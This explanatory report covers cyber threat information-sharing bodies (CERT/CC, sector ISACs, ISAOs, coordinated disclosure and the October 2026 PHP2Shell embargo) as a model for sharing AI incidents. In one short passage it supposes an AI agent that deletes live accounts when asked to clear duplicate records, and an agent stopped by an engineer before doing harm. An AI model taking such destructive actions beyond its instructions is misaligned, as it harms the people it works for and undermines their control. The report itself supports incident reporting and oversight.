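# Cyber threat information-sharing organizations as a template for AI incident sharing

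## What threat information is and who exchanges it

In cyber threat information sharing, companies and governments tell one another about attacks on their computers and the flaws that let attackers in. Many participants compete for the same customers but still exchange this information through dedicated organizations. AI developers and lawmakers have begun to copy parts of this arrangement for harms that involve AI systems.

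*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the aim of sharing as allowing "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". In an invented example, an analyst at a bank checks the network logs and finds an employee's computer contacting an unfamiliar internet address every ten minutes. The address belongs to a server from which an intruder sends commands to infected machines. The analyst blocks the address and posts it to a forum that other banks read. Within an hour, a second bank has added it to its firewall. When an employee there opens the same attachment that infected the first bank's computer, the malicious program cannot reach the intruder's server.

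Besides the address, the first bank could have shared the intruder's methods, the software flaw that let the intruder in, or a full account of the break-in. These kinds of information go out of date at different speeds, and some are far more awkward to share than others.

### From a single address to a full account

A threat indicator is a technical trace of an attack that others can search for or block. Indicators include the address in the example, web domains, the subject lines of fraudulent emails, and file hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Nearly anyone can act on an indicator. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) describes a small manufacturing subcontractor that has only basic security but can still use indicators sent by a larger partner. One service can also block threats for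 many organizations at once. A filter that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs for public bodies stopped more than 160 million of 602 billion domain lookups in 2021. A useful list of indicators can be short. The one that the same agency and its industry partners circulated for APT33, a state-sponsored hacking group, had 21 items.

Indicators lose their value as attackers change them. The security researcher David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" ranks them by how hard it is for an attacker to change what defenders block. File hashes are at the bottom, since any small change to a file produces a new hash. Addresses and domains come next, and the attacker's tools and habits are at the top. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) estimates that an attacker needs under an hour to escape a block on a file hash, a day or two to rent a new server and escape a block on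 an address, and possibly months to redesign the operation.

How long attackers' websites and servers stay online varies much more than that. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses from an industry feed, checking every half hour whether the pages were still up. Half were gone within 5.46 hours, but the average was 54 hours because a minority survived for weeks. For pages posing as the US Postal Service, the median was 1.76 hours, so the hour that passed between the two banks would have used up more than half of a typical page's remaining life. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist inside Chrome, Safari and Firefox, caught only 18% of the pages and took 4.5 days on average to catch them. Command servers last longer. Those running Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defenses that attackers have adopted, stayed online for a median of five days,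 according to Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025), which draws on daily scans of the whole internet. Censys used a single month of scans, so it could not measure lifetimes above 30 days, and its figures understate the long-lived servers.

*Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) examines how long a defender should keep looking for an old indicator, using data from a company with more than 300,000 employees and about 14 million indicators on file. Only 5,789 of those indicators ever turned up in the company's systems. Roughly 70% of these appeared soon after the indicator was created, but the rest appeared throughout the study period, some more than a year afterward. Hashes kept turning up for longer than addresses did. This doesn't quite contradict the pyramid, because although an attacker can alter a file in minutes, any old copy still in circulation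 keeps its hash. An abandoned address soon passes to an innocent customer of the same hosting company, so a defender who keeps blocking it blocks the wrong party.

An indicator reveals little about its sender if the sender takes some care. Johnson and colleagues advise organizations to share the attacker's addresses but remove their own, because a batch of network records can show how an organization's network is laid out and which security products it runs. A copy of the malicious program usually doesn't expose the sender in this way. Logs are much riskier because they can contain passwords and pieces of financial transactions.

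An attacker technique is a method of attack. APT33, for instance, would use a stolen password to plant a script in the victim's mailbox, and the script ran when the victim next opened the mail program. A defender who knows this can watch for it whatever address the group uses, so knowledge of techniques stays useful for months or longer. Fewer organizations can use it, though, because someone has to turn the description into a detection rule, and a trained analyst has to distinguish real attacks from the innocent software the rule will sometimes flag. Techniques are also hard to discover. Paine and colleagues report that in January 2023 AlienVault, an open exchange, held 5.4 million file hashes and 64.8 million domain names, but entries for only 631 attacker groups. The risk for the sender is in sharing the evidence behind the description, since security logs can reveal to attackers what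 a defender can see. Johnson and colleagues warn that attackers respond by changing their timing, methods or targets.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can use. Usually only the product's maker can repair it, and then everyone who runs the product has to install the repair. Until they do, information about the flaw helps attackers as much as defenders. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder therefore tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. News of a flaw stays useful for as long as unrepaired copies remain. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations and, as CyberScoop reported, found that in 2025 they fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. The median time to a full repair was 43 days. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at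 minus seven days, which puts the first attack a week before the maker's fix, though a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could pull that mean down a long way. A company that learned of a flaw from its own break-in reveals more by reporting it than an outside researcher, who gives nothing away by reporting a flaw found in a laboratory.

An incident account describes how an intruder got in during one attack, what they did there, how long the victim took to notice and what the victim lost. It can contain all the other kinds of information, and its lessons can stay useful after that attacker is no longer a threat. It is useful to people who design systems and set budgets as well as those who run firewalls. It is also the hardest kind to share, because it describes the sender's own failure. In one scenario from Johnson and colleagues' guide, a large retailer loses millions of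 card numbers. It tells its customers about the theft but doesn't release details of how the attack worked, and within weeks the same methods succeed against several other retailers.

Senders often deal with the embarrassment by leaving out detail. Paine and colleagues, who write from experience in the field, say that people censor themselves more in groups that are larger, that lack strong trust, or that include members they think are less expert. A defender who receives only an address, without details of what it did or when it was last seen, has little basis for deciding whether to block it or just monitor it.

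### The bodies that carry it

It matters who receives threat information, and four kinds of organization have developed that share it with different groups. A response team, or CERT (computer emergency response team) or CSIRT (computer security incident response team), receives reports of attacks and flaws and coordinates the response. A sector center, or ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center), is a membership organization for exchanging threat information within one industry. A vetted private group admits people or firms only after existing members vouch for them. A government program, such as the US Department of Homeland Security's Automated Indicator Sharing initiative, passes indicators between public agencies and companies.

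US policy also has a broader category, the Information Sharing and Analysis Organization (ISAO), for groups that need not be based on a sector. A large bank might belong to several information-sharing organizations at once. Senders commonly mark information with a color from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which sets how far recipients may share it. Recipients may not share information marked red, the strictest level, with anyone outside the original exchange.

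Members of sharing organizations do not always contribute. Many organizations only consume indicators, as Johnson and colleagues observe, and some lack the staff or equipment to do more. Taking what others share while contributing little or nothing is free-riding, whatever the reason.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Suppose the intruder at the first bank also copied customer records. The bank must get the intruder out, may have to notify a regulator, and may want to warn other banks. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates these tasks, which people often group together as "information sharing". The Forum (FMF) is the industry body through which several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, exchange safety and security information.

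| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Several directions, among companies, researchers and governments | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After a defined event, within a set period | Usually one way, from a company to an authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

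A disclosure to the same recipient can be either information sharing or incident reporting. A developer that briefs a government office about a worrying test result because it thinks the office ought to know is sharing information. If the same developer notifies the same office because an event has met a legal definition, it is reporting an incident. Companies can also report incidents voluntarily, which makes the distinction a little less clear, but the main difference is that reporting responds to a specific event, while sharing doesn't require one.

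The Frontier Model Forum argues that confusing the three is harmful. If a remark in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will say less there. A law that defines reportable incidents too broadly will overwhelm the authority with trivial reports, and a deadline that assumes the company has already found the root cause will produce unreliable ones. A duty to report also doesn't ensure that anyone can act on the reports. The brief draws these warnings mostly from other industries and offers no data on AI incidents. A reporting law would also bind the Forum's members, who have an obvious interest in narrow definitions. One can accept the distinction and still want broader reporting duties than the Forum does.

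### The AI events in question

AI misuse means a person using an AI system to do harm, or attacking or copying the system itself. An example is a fraudster using a chatbot to write thousands of convincing emails to a bank's customers. AI failure means an AI system doing harm, or behaving in unintended ways, without an attacker. An example is an AI agent that deletes live accounts when the bank tells it to clear out duplicate records.

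A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when an engineer notices that an AI agent is about to do something harmful and stops it. The Frontier Model Forum expects many near misses to fall below any sensible threshold for formal reporting, and it considers voluntary sharing the better channel for them. Voluntary sharing depends on developers being willing to describe embarrassing events that outsiders would not otherwise hear about.

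A developer sharing information about any of these events faces much the same choices as the bank with its logs. It has to judge how soon the information will go stale, which recipients could use it, and how much it would reveal about the developer's own systems. People in cybersecurity have worked out ways to handle these choices for addresses, techniques, flaws and accounts of break-ins. The question is which parts of that arrangement would also work for information about AI.

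## Neutral coordination centers, from the Morris worm of 1988 to national response teams

The oldest part of that arrangement dates from November 2, 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. It got in by guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in common Unix programs, such as the mail program. Morris seems to have intended no damage, but the worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they could do no other work. Within hours it had spread to perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

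Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and had working fixes in about a day, but they struggled to get them to anyone else. Many sites had disconnected from the network for safety, so they couldn't receive the email that carried the fixes. Many users didn't know whom to tell. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that no lead agency was responsible for the internet as a whole. It recommended that the president's science adviser arrange for an interagency group to act as an "Internet security focal point".

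Within weeks of the worm, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had already asked the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, to set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the new center's charter was to help experts communicate, serve as a central point for identifying and correcting flaws, and be a model for other response teams.

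Other teams soon formed but had trouble reaching one another. In October 1989 a second worm, called WANK, spread through machines at NASA and the Department of Energy, and the teams working on it coordinated badly. In 1990 several teams founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has more than 700 member teams. FIRST leaves incident handling to its members. It requires existing members to sponsor new ones, so that a team in one country can call a team in another and have some reason to trust it. It also maintains shared standards, including the Traffic Light Protocol and CVSS, a ten-point scale for rating the severity of security flaws.

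Many of those are national teams, which a government has formally recognized as responsible for its country. CERT/CC explains that they can be inside or outside government. Japan's is an independent body, while Finland's is part of the communications regulator, so a Finnish telephone company that asks for help is asking its own regulator. The United States created US-CERT within the Department of Homeland Security in 2003 and later merged it into the agency CISA. A 2016 European Union directive required every member state to designate at least one response team, and its 2022 successor requires each state to name a team to coordinate the disclosure of security flaws.

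### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Most people who find a flaw report it directly to the product's maker, as CERT/CC recommends. They tend to bring in a coordinator when they are new to the process, lack the time to see it through, are in a dispute with the maker, or have found a flaw that affects many makers. A finder who fears a lawsuit can ask the coordinator to pass on the report without naming them. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests this for makers with a history of threatening people.

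The coordinator's analysts first check whether the flaw is real. CERT/CC also turns away some valid reports because they are minor or it lacks the staff. Validation has become more work now that AI tools make reports so easy to produce. Between July 1 and October 21, 2026, the security team for PHP, a scripting language for websites, published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

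The coordinator then has to find every affected maker, which can be the hardest step. If the flaw is in a software library, one team can write the fix, but every company whose product contains the library has to pass it on. If the flaw is in a shared standard, each company that implemented the standard has to write its own fix. In 2008 CERT/CC helped organize this kind of repair to the domain name system, which translates web names into addresses, and many makers released their fixes on the same day. For a weakness common to a whole class of AI models, CERT/CC has had trouble working out who the maker is.

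CERT/CC contacts the makers through an online platform and asks whether the report is accurate, whether they have already fixed the flaw and, if not, when they expect to. From then on, everyone involved is under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a common date. CERT/CC also briefs some people who have nothing to fix, including makers whose products turn out to be unaffected and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. These people can help with the solution or prepare for the fix, but CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that leaks become more likely as the number of parties and the length of the embargo grow.

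The embargo has a default limit of 45 days. Through the 1990s CERT/CC generally waited for a fix before publishing anything, and researchers who lost patience posted flaws in full on a mailing list called Bugtraq. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on the same list that it would publish after 45 days whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps this limit. CERT/CC can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organization and thinks a shorter one wouldn't help. It believes having no deadline would be worse, because finders would go back to publishing on their own to force the makers to act.

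At the end of the period, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note with credit to the finder and instructions for users. A maker can add a statement, and CERT/CC prints it word for word even if it contradicts the center's own analysis.

The note normally carries a CVE identifier, a number such as CVE-2026-109618 from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Before the list began in 1999, two security products could use different names for the same flaw, and a customer couldn't easily tell whether the names referred to one flaw or two. MITRE, a nonprofit research company, runs the list with US government money. Makers and other approved organizations assign most of the numbers, and CERT/CC assigns one when no affected maker can or will.

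### The price of being neutral

CERT/CC has no product to sell, so a software maker can describe a half-finished fix to it without helping a rival. It also cannot fine anyone, so admitting a flaw to it carries less legal risk than telling a regulator. Because it is independent of the industry, it can give advice that no software maker would. In 2004 it told people to consider a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one, which shocked many people at the time.

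But because CERT/CC can't punish anyone, it also can't make anyone act. If a maker ignores its messages, CERT/CC can only publish the flaw, and users then learn of a danger that has no fix. The threat of publication works well on companies that care about their reputation and have staff to write a fix. It works much less well on small manufacturers that have never received a security report, and CERT/CC says it deals with many of these.

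A neutral center also needs funding. The disclosure guide by Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) acknowledges Defense Department funding, as expected given the center's origins. CERT/CC's disclosure policy also lists "sponsors" among those who may learn of a flaw before the public does, which is awkward for a neutral center. A maker outside the United States that reports a flaw to CERT/CC has to accept that the US government may hear about it before it is fixed.

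The dispute over Tor made that worry more concrete. Tor is a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. In the first half of 2014, someone added hostile computers to the network to unmask people who ran or visited hidden sites. Two CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile arranged to speak at the Black Hat security conference about a cheap way to identify Tor users, but the conference withdrew the talk at the request of the university's lawyers. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, said the researchers had given it only hints about their method. It found the hostile computers itself in July.

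In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called this inaccurate, the university said it complied with subpoenas and received no money for doing so, and nobody has publicly proved the payment. In February 2016 a federal judge in Seattle confirmed that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had recorded the internet address of a man accused of helping to run an online drug market. The institute recorded the address during Tor research funded by the Defense Department, and investigators obtained it by subpoena.

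The subpoena matters more for information sharing than the money does. CERT/CC has no power to punish, but a court can make it hand over information that prosecutors want. A company deciding what to tell a neutral center therefore has to consider everyone who could compel the center to disclose it. The episode also hurt the center's standing as an example to follow. People at the institution that teaches others to report a flaw to the software's maker first had found a serious weakness in Tor and, by the Tor Project's account, had not properly reported it to the project.

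The second strain was purely financial. On April 15, 2025, a letter leaked in which MITRE warned the CVE program's board that its government contract would run out the next day. The agency CISA extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment, and later said the problem was contract administration, not a shortage of funds. The program never stopped numbering flaws, but a list that security teams across the world use every day had come within hours of losing its only funder, and many of those teams had not realized it had just one. Some board members announced a foundation to take over the program, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database of flaws that May. More databases would make the system harder to shut down, but they could also bring back the confusion of names that CVE was meant to end.

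### The PHP embargo of October 2026

By some estimates, PHP runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers nearly kept an embargo on two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server. A small group from PHP, OpenAI and the security firms Calif and Wiz handled the embargo among themselves.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) frankly describes the worse flaw's long history. In 2024 a developer fixing something else noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to exploit this. Every proposed fix risked breaking something or exposing sites to a different attack. The security team made decisions by consensus, and the work stalled for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls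 the delay "a structural failure".

On August 11, 2026, Calif, which was auditing PHP through an OpenAI program, reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and Wiz reported it on August 24. Three reports in two weeks suggest that an embargo might not keep the flaw from attackers, who could presumably find it with similar tools.

A 45-day deadline counted from August 11 would have fallen on September 25. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says the developers proposed their fix that same day. They didn't finish the final version, which changed 390 files, until October 18. CERT/CC's exception for changes to core components might well have covered a case like this, so missing the default deadline isn't evidence that the group was slow. But the flaw had to stay secret for more than two months,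 and the secret was shared with companies that distribute PHP, which received the patch in advance so that their customers could update at once.

The group planned to release the fix on Thursday, October 22. The two CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC that Tuesday. Screenshots of an anonymous post spread, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies survived after the firm deleted it. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that people everywhere started hunting for the flaws and trying to build attacks. The maintainers moved the release up to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that they could not release the fix immediately because they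 were still packaging it.

At 07:41 that Wednesday, Chainguard, one of the distributors with advance access, published software containing the fix. Its customers could protect themselves, but anyone else could compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of working attacks justified publishing early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports don't withstand scrutiny.

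Later reports make Lorenc's case look a little better. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) report that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, three days before the leak, so someone outside the group may already have known about them. Active exploitation is a standard reason to end an embargo early, and the maintainers had publicly reserved the right to do so. But it is a reason to release the fix to everybody, and Chainguard's decision helped only its own users.

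The leak also hurt defenders by giving them incomplete information. Daubois found that the rumors were right about the flaws' severity but mostly wrong about what to do. The most common advice, to switch off a particular setting, helped only against the less serious flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read included the temporary measure that the official advisory listed first for the more serious one. For about a day, administrators who followed the news closely could easily have believed they were protected when they weren't.

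More than 30 British government services went offline as a precaution, along with Dutch, German, Belgian and French government sites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the feared wave of break-ins mostly didn't happen. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The outcome can't settle that, because the shutdowns and the rush to patch may have prevented the break-ins.

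The repair was also incomplete. In November, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them came from a gap in the October fix. At least 758,000 internet addresses were showing versions of PHP so old that the project no longer repairs them, so their owners would have had no official patch to install even if the embargo had held.

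## Sector sharing centers after the presidential directive of 1998

CERT/CC takes reports from anyone, in any industry. In 1998 the US government also began asking individual industries to organize. Private companies controlled more than 80% of the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and a presidential commission had warned in 1997 that poor computer security left it exposed. President Bill Clinton responded in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63.

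According to the Clinton Administration's (1998) white paper, the directive gave each industry a lead federal department, such as the Treasury for banking and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. An official from that department and a representative of the industry would assess the industry's weaknesses and recommend how to fix them. They would also plan how to detect an attack, contain it and restore service. Clinton wanted the country to be able to protect its infrastructure within five years.

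The directive also told officials to "strongly encourage" companies to create an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The white paper describes a single clearinghouse for all the industries and leaves its design to the companies. It suggests modeling the center partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and gives it no role in regulation or policing. Industries instead built separate centers, an approach that a January 2000 national plan encouraged.

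The administration kept the model private and voluntary partly on principle, since it preferred market incentives and considered regulation a last resort. It also needed information that only the companies had, and thought they would engage more fully if nobody forced them. The drawback was that no one could require companies to join or members to report anything. The administration seems to have expected some reluctance, because it ordered studies of the lawsuits that sharing might lead to, the laws that might obstruct it, and the protection of trade secrets.

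### How a center works

Suppose a water utility finds an intruder in the computers that run its pumps. If it belongs to the industry's center, the Water ISAC, it can report this through a secure website. The center is staffed around the clock, and its analysts work out what the report could mean for other utilities and can warn them by encrypted email. GAO's April 2004 testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, found this basic design in most sectors. Some centers pass a report to outsiders, including the government, only if the member that sent it agrees. Members can often stay anonymous. The universities' center keeps institutions' names out of its public reports and gives sensitive details only to the institutions affected.

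The centers differed more in who ran them and who paid for them. The table describes six of them, based on what they told GAO in 2003 and 2004. The coverage figures are the centers' own estimates.

| Center | Opened | Operator | Funding | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | January 2000 | Federal government, working with company representatives | Federal; companies pay their own staff | 95% of landline providers |
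| Electricity | October 2000 | The industry's reliability council | The council's budget | Over 90% of the council's members |
| Information technology | December 2000 | Contractor | Founding members, then annual fees of up to $40,000 | 85–90% of the industry |
| Food | February 2002 | Volunteers from trade associations | None | Over 40 trade associations |
| Water | December 2002 | Contractor | Annual fees of $750 to $7,500 and a federal grant | Utilities serving 80% of customers |
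| Public transit | January 2003 | Contractor | Federal grant | Under 5% of agencies, carrying 60–70% of riders |

As the transit figures show, a center could cover most of an industry's customers and still miss nearly all of its companies. Small companies often needed the most help and had the least money for fees or security staff. Several centers therefore offered a free basic tier, and the one for oil and gas companies stopped charging fees in 2003 after the Department of Energy agreed to fund it. The food center's members were so worried about privacy that the center did no analysis of its own and relied on the Department of Homeland Security for it.

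### A slow start

Almost three years after the directive, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2001) found only four centers, for finance, telecommunications, electricity and information technology. The electricity and telecommunications centers were mostly new names for older bodies that had done similar work since 1968 and 1984, respectively. By July 2004, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004) listed 15. Ten of these opened after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which probably did more than the directive to get them started. Agriculture, health care, the defense industry and shipping still had none.

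The administration had expected the centers to exchange information with the National Infrastructure Protection Center, a warning center inside the FBI. In 2001 only the electricity center was both sending and receiving information. The electricity center and the FBI had agreed in advance on what power companies should report, such as unplanned outages and serious threats to their computers, and on how the FBI would handle the reports. In December 2000 information from the industry led to the detection of a potentially damaging attack method and to a public warning.

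The telecommunications center had sent the FBI no incident reports. Its members used different monitoring software and had different internal standards, so they couldn't agree on what was serious enough to report. In May 2000, the banks' center, whose rules excluded the government, knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the FBI's center did but didn't warn it.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003) examined five sector sharing centers. Four said they reported one to four incidents a month to the FBI's center. Officials at the fifth, for oil and gas, said they had reported none, but the report elsewhere lists it among the centers that sent reports. Three of the five kept a library of past incidents that companies could use but the government couldn't.

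It's hard to know how many reports the sector centers should have sent. They passed on only events above an agreed threshold, and officials at the FBI's center thought the volume of reports might be appropriate. But CERT/CC received 82,094 incident reports in 2002, and the director of the CERT centers estimated that as many as 80% of security incidents went unreported, mostly because victims hadn't noticed them or didn't want to tell anyone.

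The government also gave the centers little information in return. In 2001 the FBI's center had 13 of the 24 analysts it thought it needed, and most of its warnings concerned attacks already underway. The information technology center complained that the FBI's alerts often repeated the sector centers' own reports and usually came later. In 2004 centers were still telling GAO that they wanted more information from the government, and wanted it to be more specific and timely.

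### Why companies held back

All five centers in the 2003 review named public-records requests as an obstacle. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Once a power company describes a break-in to the FBI, its account is a federal record that a journalist or a competitor can request. The act already had an exemption for confidential business information, but a company couldn't be sure in advance that an agency or a court would apply it.

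Members of two centers feared antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on or tell one another. Telecommunications companies worried more about lawsuits, since a report about a network fault often involves another company's equipment or service. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2001), a study of 11 sharing groups, found that members also feared leaks, which could lose them customers and give competitors an advantage.

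The groups in that study relied heavily on members knowing each other personally to overcome this fear. They met regularly, and some refused to let a member send a substitute, because people share more with someone they have met before. They could also cut off a member who broke the rules, though they rarely had to. This approach is harder to reproduce in a center with hundreds of members who mostly interact with it through a website.

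In 2004 a council of 11 sector centers suggested that the greatest barriers to sharing might be practical. A company can easily foresee the costs and risks of sharing but often has trouble seeing the benefits. If the council was right, changes to the law could help only to a limited extent.

### The first legal answers

The first reassurance on antitrust came in October 2000. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, had asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange good security practices, such as how to test a network for weaknesses, and information about flaws in particular products, which they would also share with the manufacturers. It thought it might later add reports of attacks in progress.

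The institute promised to restrict the exchange to physical and computer security. Participants wouldn't discuss equipment prices or reveal their own prices, capacity or future plans. Neither they nor the institute would recommend for or against any manufacturer's products, and each company would make its own purchasing decisions. Any company directly involved in producing or distributing energy could join on equal terms, so large companies couldn't use the exchange to disadvantage small ones.

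On those terms, the Department of Justice (2000) replied that it was "not presently inclined to initiate antitrust enforcement action". It added that the exchange could even help competition if it made security cheaper and customers got some of the savings. But the letter covered only one plan, and the department reserved the right to sue if the exchange harmed competition in practice. The letter also did not prevent private companies from suing. These limits may be why two centers still listed antitrust as a worry more than two years later. In April 2014, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission cited the letter in a general statement that antitrust law should not hinder legitimate security sharing. They reasoned, much as the department had in 2000, that information about threats is usually technical and very different from information about prices or business plans.

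The Critical Infrastructure Information Act, part of the Homeland Security Act of November 2002, protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. The department can't release this information under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials may generally use it only to protect infrastructure. The act also limits its use in civil lawsuits and by state and local governments, and federal employees who improperly disclose it can face penalties.

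Critics, including Senator Patrick Leahy, objected that the existing exemption for business information was enough and that companies could use the new one to hide hazards from the public. The act reduces that danger somewhat by protecting only what a company submits. A regulator or plaintiff who gets the same facts another way can still use them. This limit also makes the act less useful to a company that mainly fears being sued. The act also has no antitrust exemption for companies that share with one another.

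The department didn't open its program for receiving protected information until February 2004, 15 months after the act became law. A company has to submit information through this program, and officials decide whether it qualifies, so a sector center couldn't assume that anything it told a federal official was protected. In 2003 GAO thought it was too early to say whether the act would increase sharing, and in July 2004 the banks' center still gave the government no access to its database.

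### Groups without a sector

The sector model left out companies outside the designated industries. In 2004 the council of sector centers suggested a general center to cover them. President Barack Obama addressed this gap in February 2015 with Executive Order 13691 (Federal Register, 2015), which directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to "strongly encourage" the formation of ISAOs, a term the 2002 act had already defined. An ISAO can serve a sector, a region or "any other affinity", and can form in response to a particular new threat. Its members can be companies, public bodies or both. A group of AI developers could therefore start one without waiting for the government to declare AI a critical industry.

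The order had the department choose a nonprofit to write common standards for these groups. Defense Daily reported that the standards would be voluntary, and a group can call itself an ISAO without following them. The department chose a team led by the University of Texas at San Antonio, which published its first guides in 2016. The guides explain how to set up a group, what services it might offer and how it should handle private information.

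Credit unions, ports and sports organizations were among those that formed ISAOs. Nobody has to register one, so there is no reliable count. Other new groups, such as those for space companies and nonprofits, called themselves ISACs instead. The newer label probably gave founders too little reason to prefer it. A president can't protect companies from lawsuits by executive order, and when Congress passed CISA 2015 that December, companies didn't have to belong to an ISAO to get its protections.

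Neither the directive nor the order dealt with free-riding. The Cyber Threat Alliance, founded in 2014 by Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, requires its members to contribute. At first each member had to supply at least 1,000 new malware samples a day. In 2017 the alliance became an independent nonprofit with a system that scores submissions, so members can't meet the requirement just by sending large amounts of worthless data. The alliance removes information about victims but shows members who sent each item. Its members have reason to want credit for good work, whereas sector centers usually offer anonymity to encourage sharing.

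Members also warn one another about research they are about to publish. In May 2018 Cisco, which had joined the year before, told the other members about VPNFilter, malicious software on about half a million routers and storage devices, before announcing it publicly. The warning let them prepare to protect their customers as soon as the news came out.

A compulsory quota suits security companies because they collect threat indicators in their daily business, mostly from attacks on others. A water utility might go a year without seeing anything worth reporting, and when it does, the report may describe its own failure. If the Water ISAC had imposed a similar quota, it would probably have received a lot of trivial reports and lost many of the small utilities it was trying to recruit.

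## Economic models of sharing and free-riding, from 2003

Five years after the presidential directive, economists began to model when a company gains by sharing information and when it does better by free-riding. In the main models, two firms choose how much to spend on security and how much to tell each other. The conclusions differ a good deal, mostly because the economists made different assumptions about customers and about how a break-in at one firm affects the other.

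### Sharing as a substitute for spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, start with a firm that has one set of data to protect, such as its customer records. A break-in would cost firm 1 a fixed amount, L₁. The firm spends x₁ on security. Its partner spends x₂ and passes on a fraction θ₂ of what it learns from that spending. Both kinds of effort make a break-in less likely, with diminishing returns. If P₁ is the probability of a break-in, firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimize its total expected cost:

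cost₁ = P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

This model assumes that sharing itself has no drawbacks, such as leaks, embarrassment or staff time. It also assumes that a firm gains no customers when a rival is breached. Gordon and colleagues left out that effect deliberately, because a company that profits from a rival's trouble has an obvious reason not to share, and they were looking for less obvious reasons.

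In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend $100 if it were alone, and each shares half of what it learns. If the firms spend x₁ and x₂, firm 1 needs to spend only 100 − 0.5x₂, and firm 2 only 100 − 0.5x₁. Both firms meet their needs when each spends $66.67. Each gets another $33.33 worth of protection from its partner, so it is as secure as it would be alone for a third less money.

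With other formulas for P₁, sharing can make security better or worse. One formula Gordon and colleagues use is P₁ = 1/((x₁ + 1)(θ₂x₂ + 1)). If a break-in costs 100, each firm spends 9 without sharing and has a 10% chance of a break-in. If both firms share three quarters of what they learn, each spends 4 and the chance falls to 5%. With another formula, sharing leads the firm to cut its spending so far that the chance rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than the extra risk costs it. A government therefore can't assume that sharing will improve security, even when it saves firms money.

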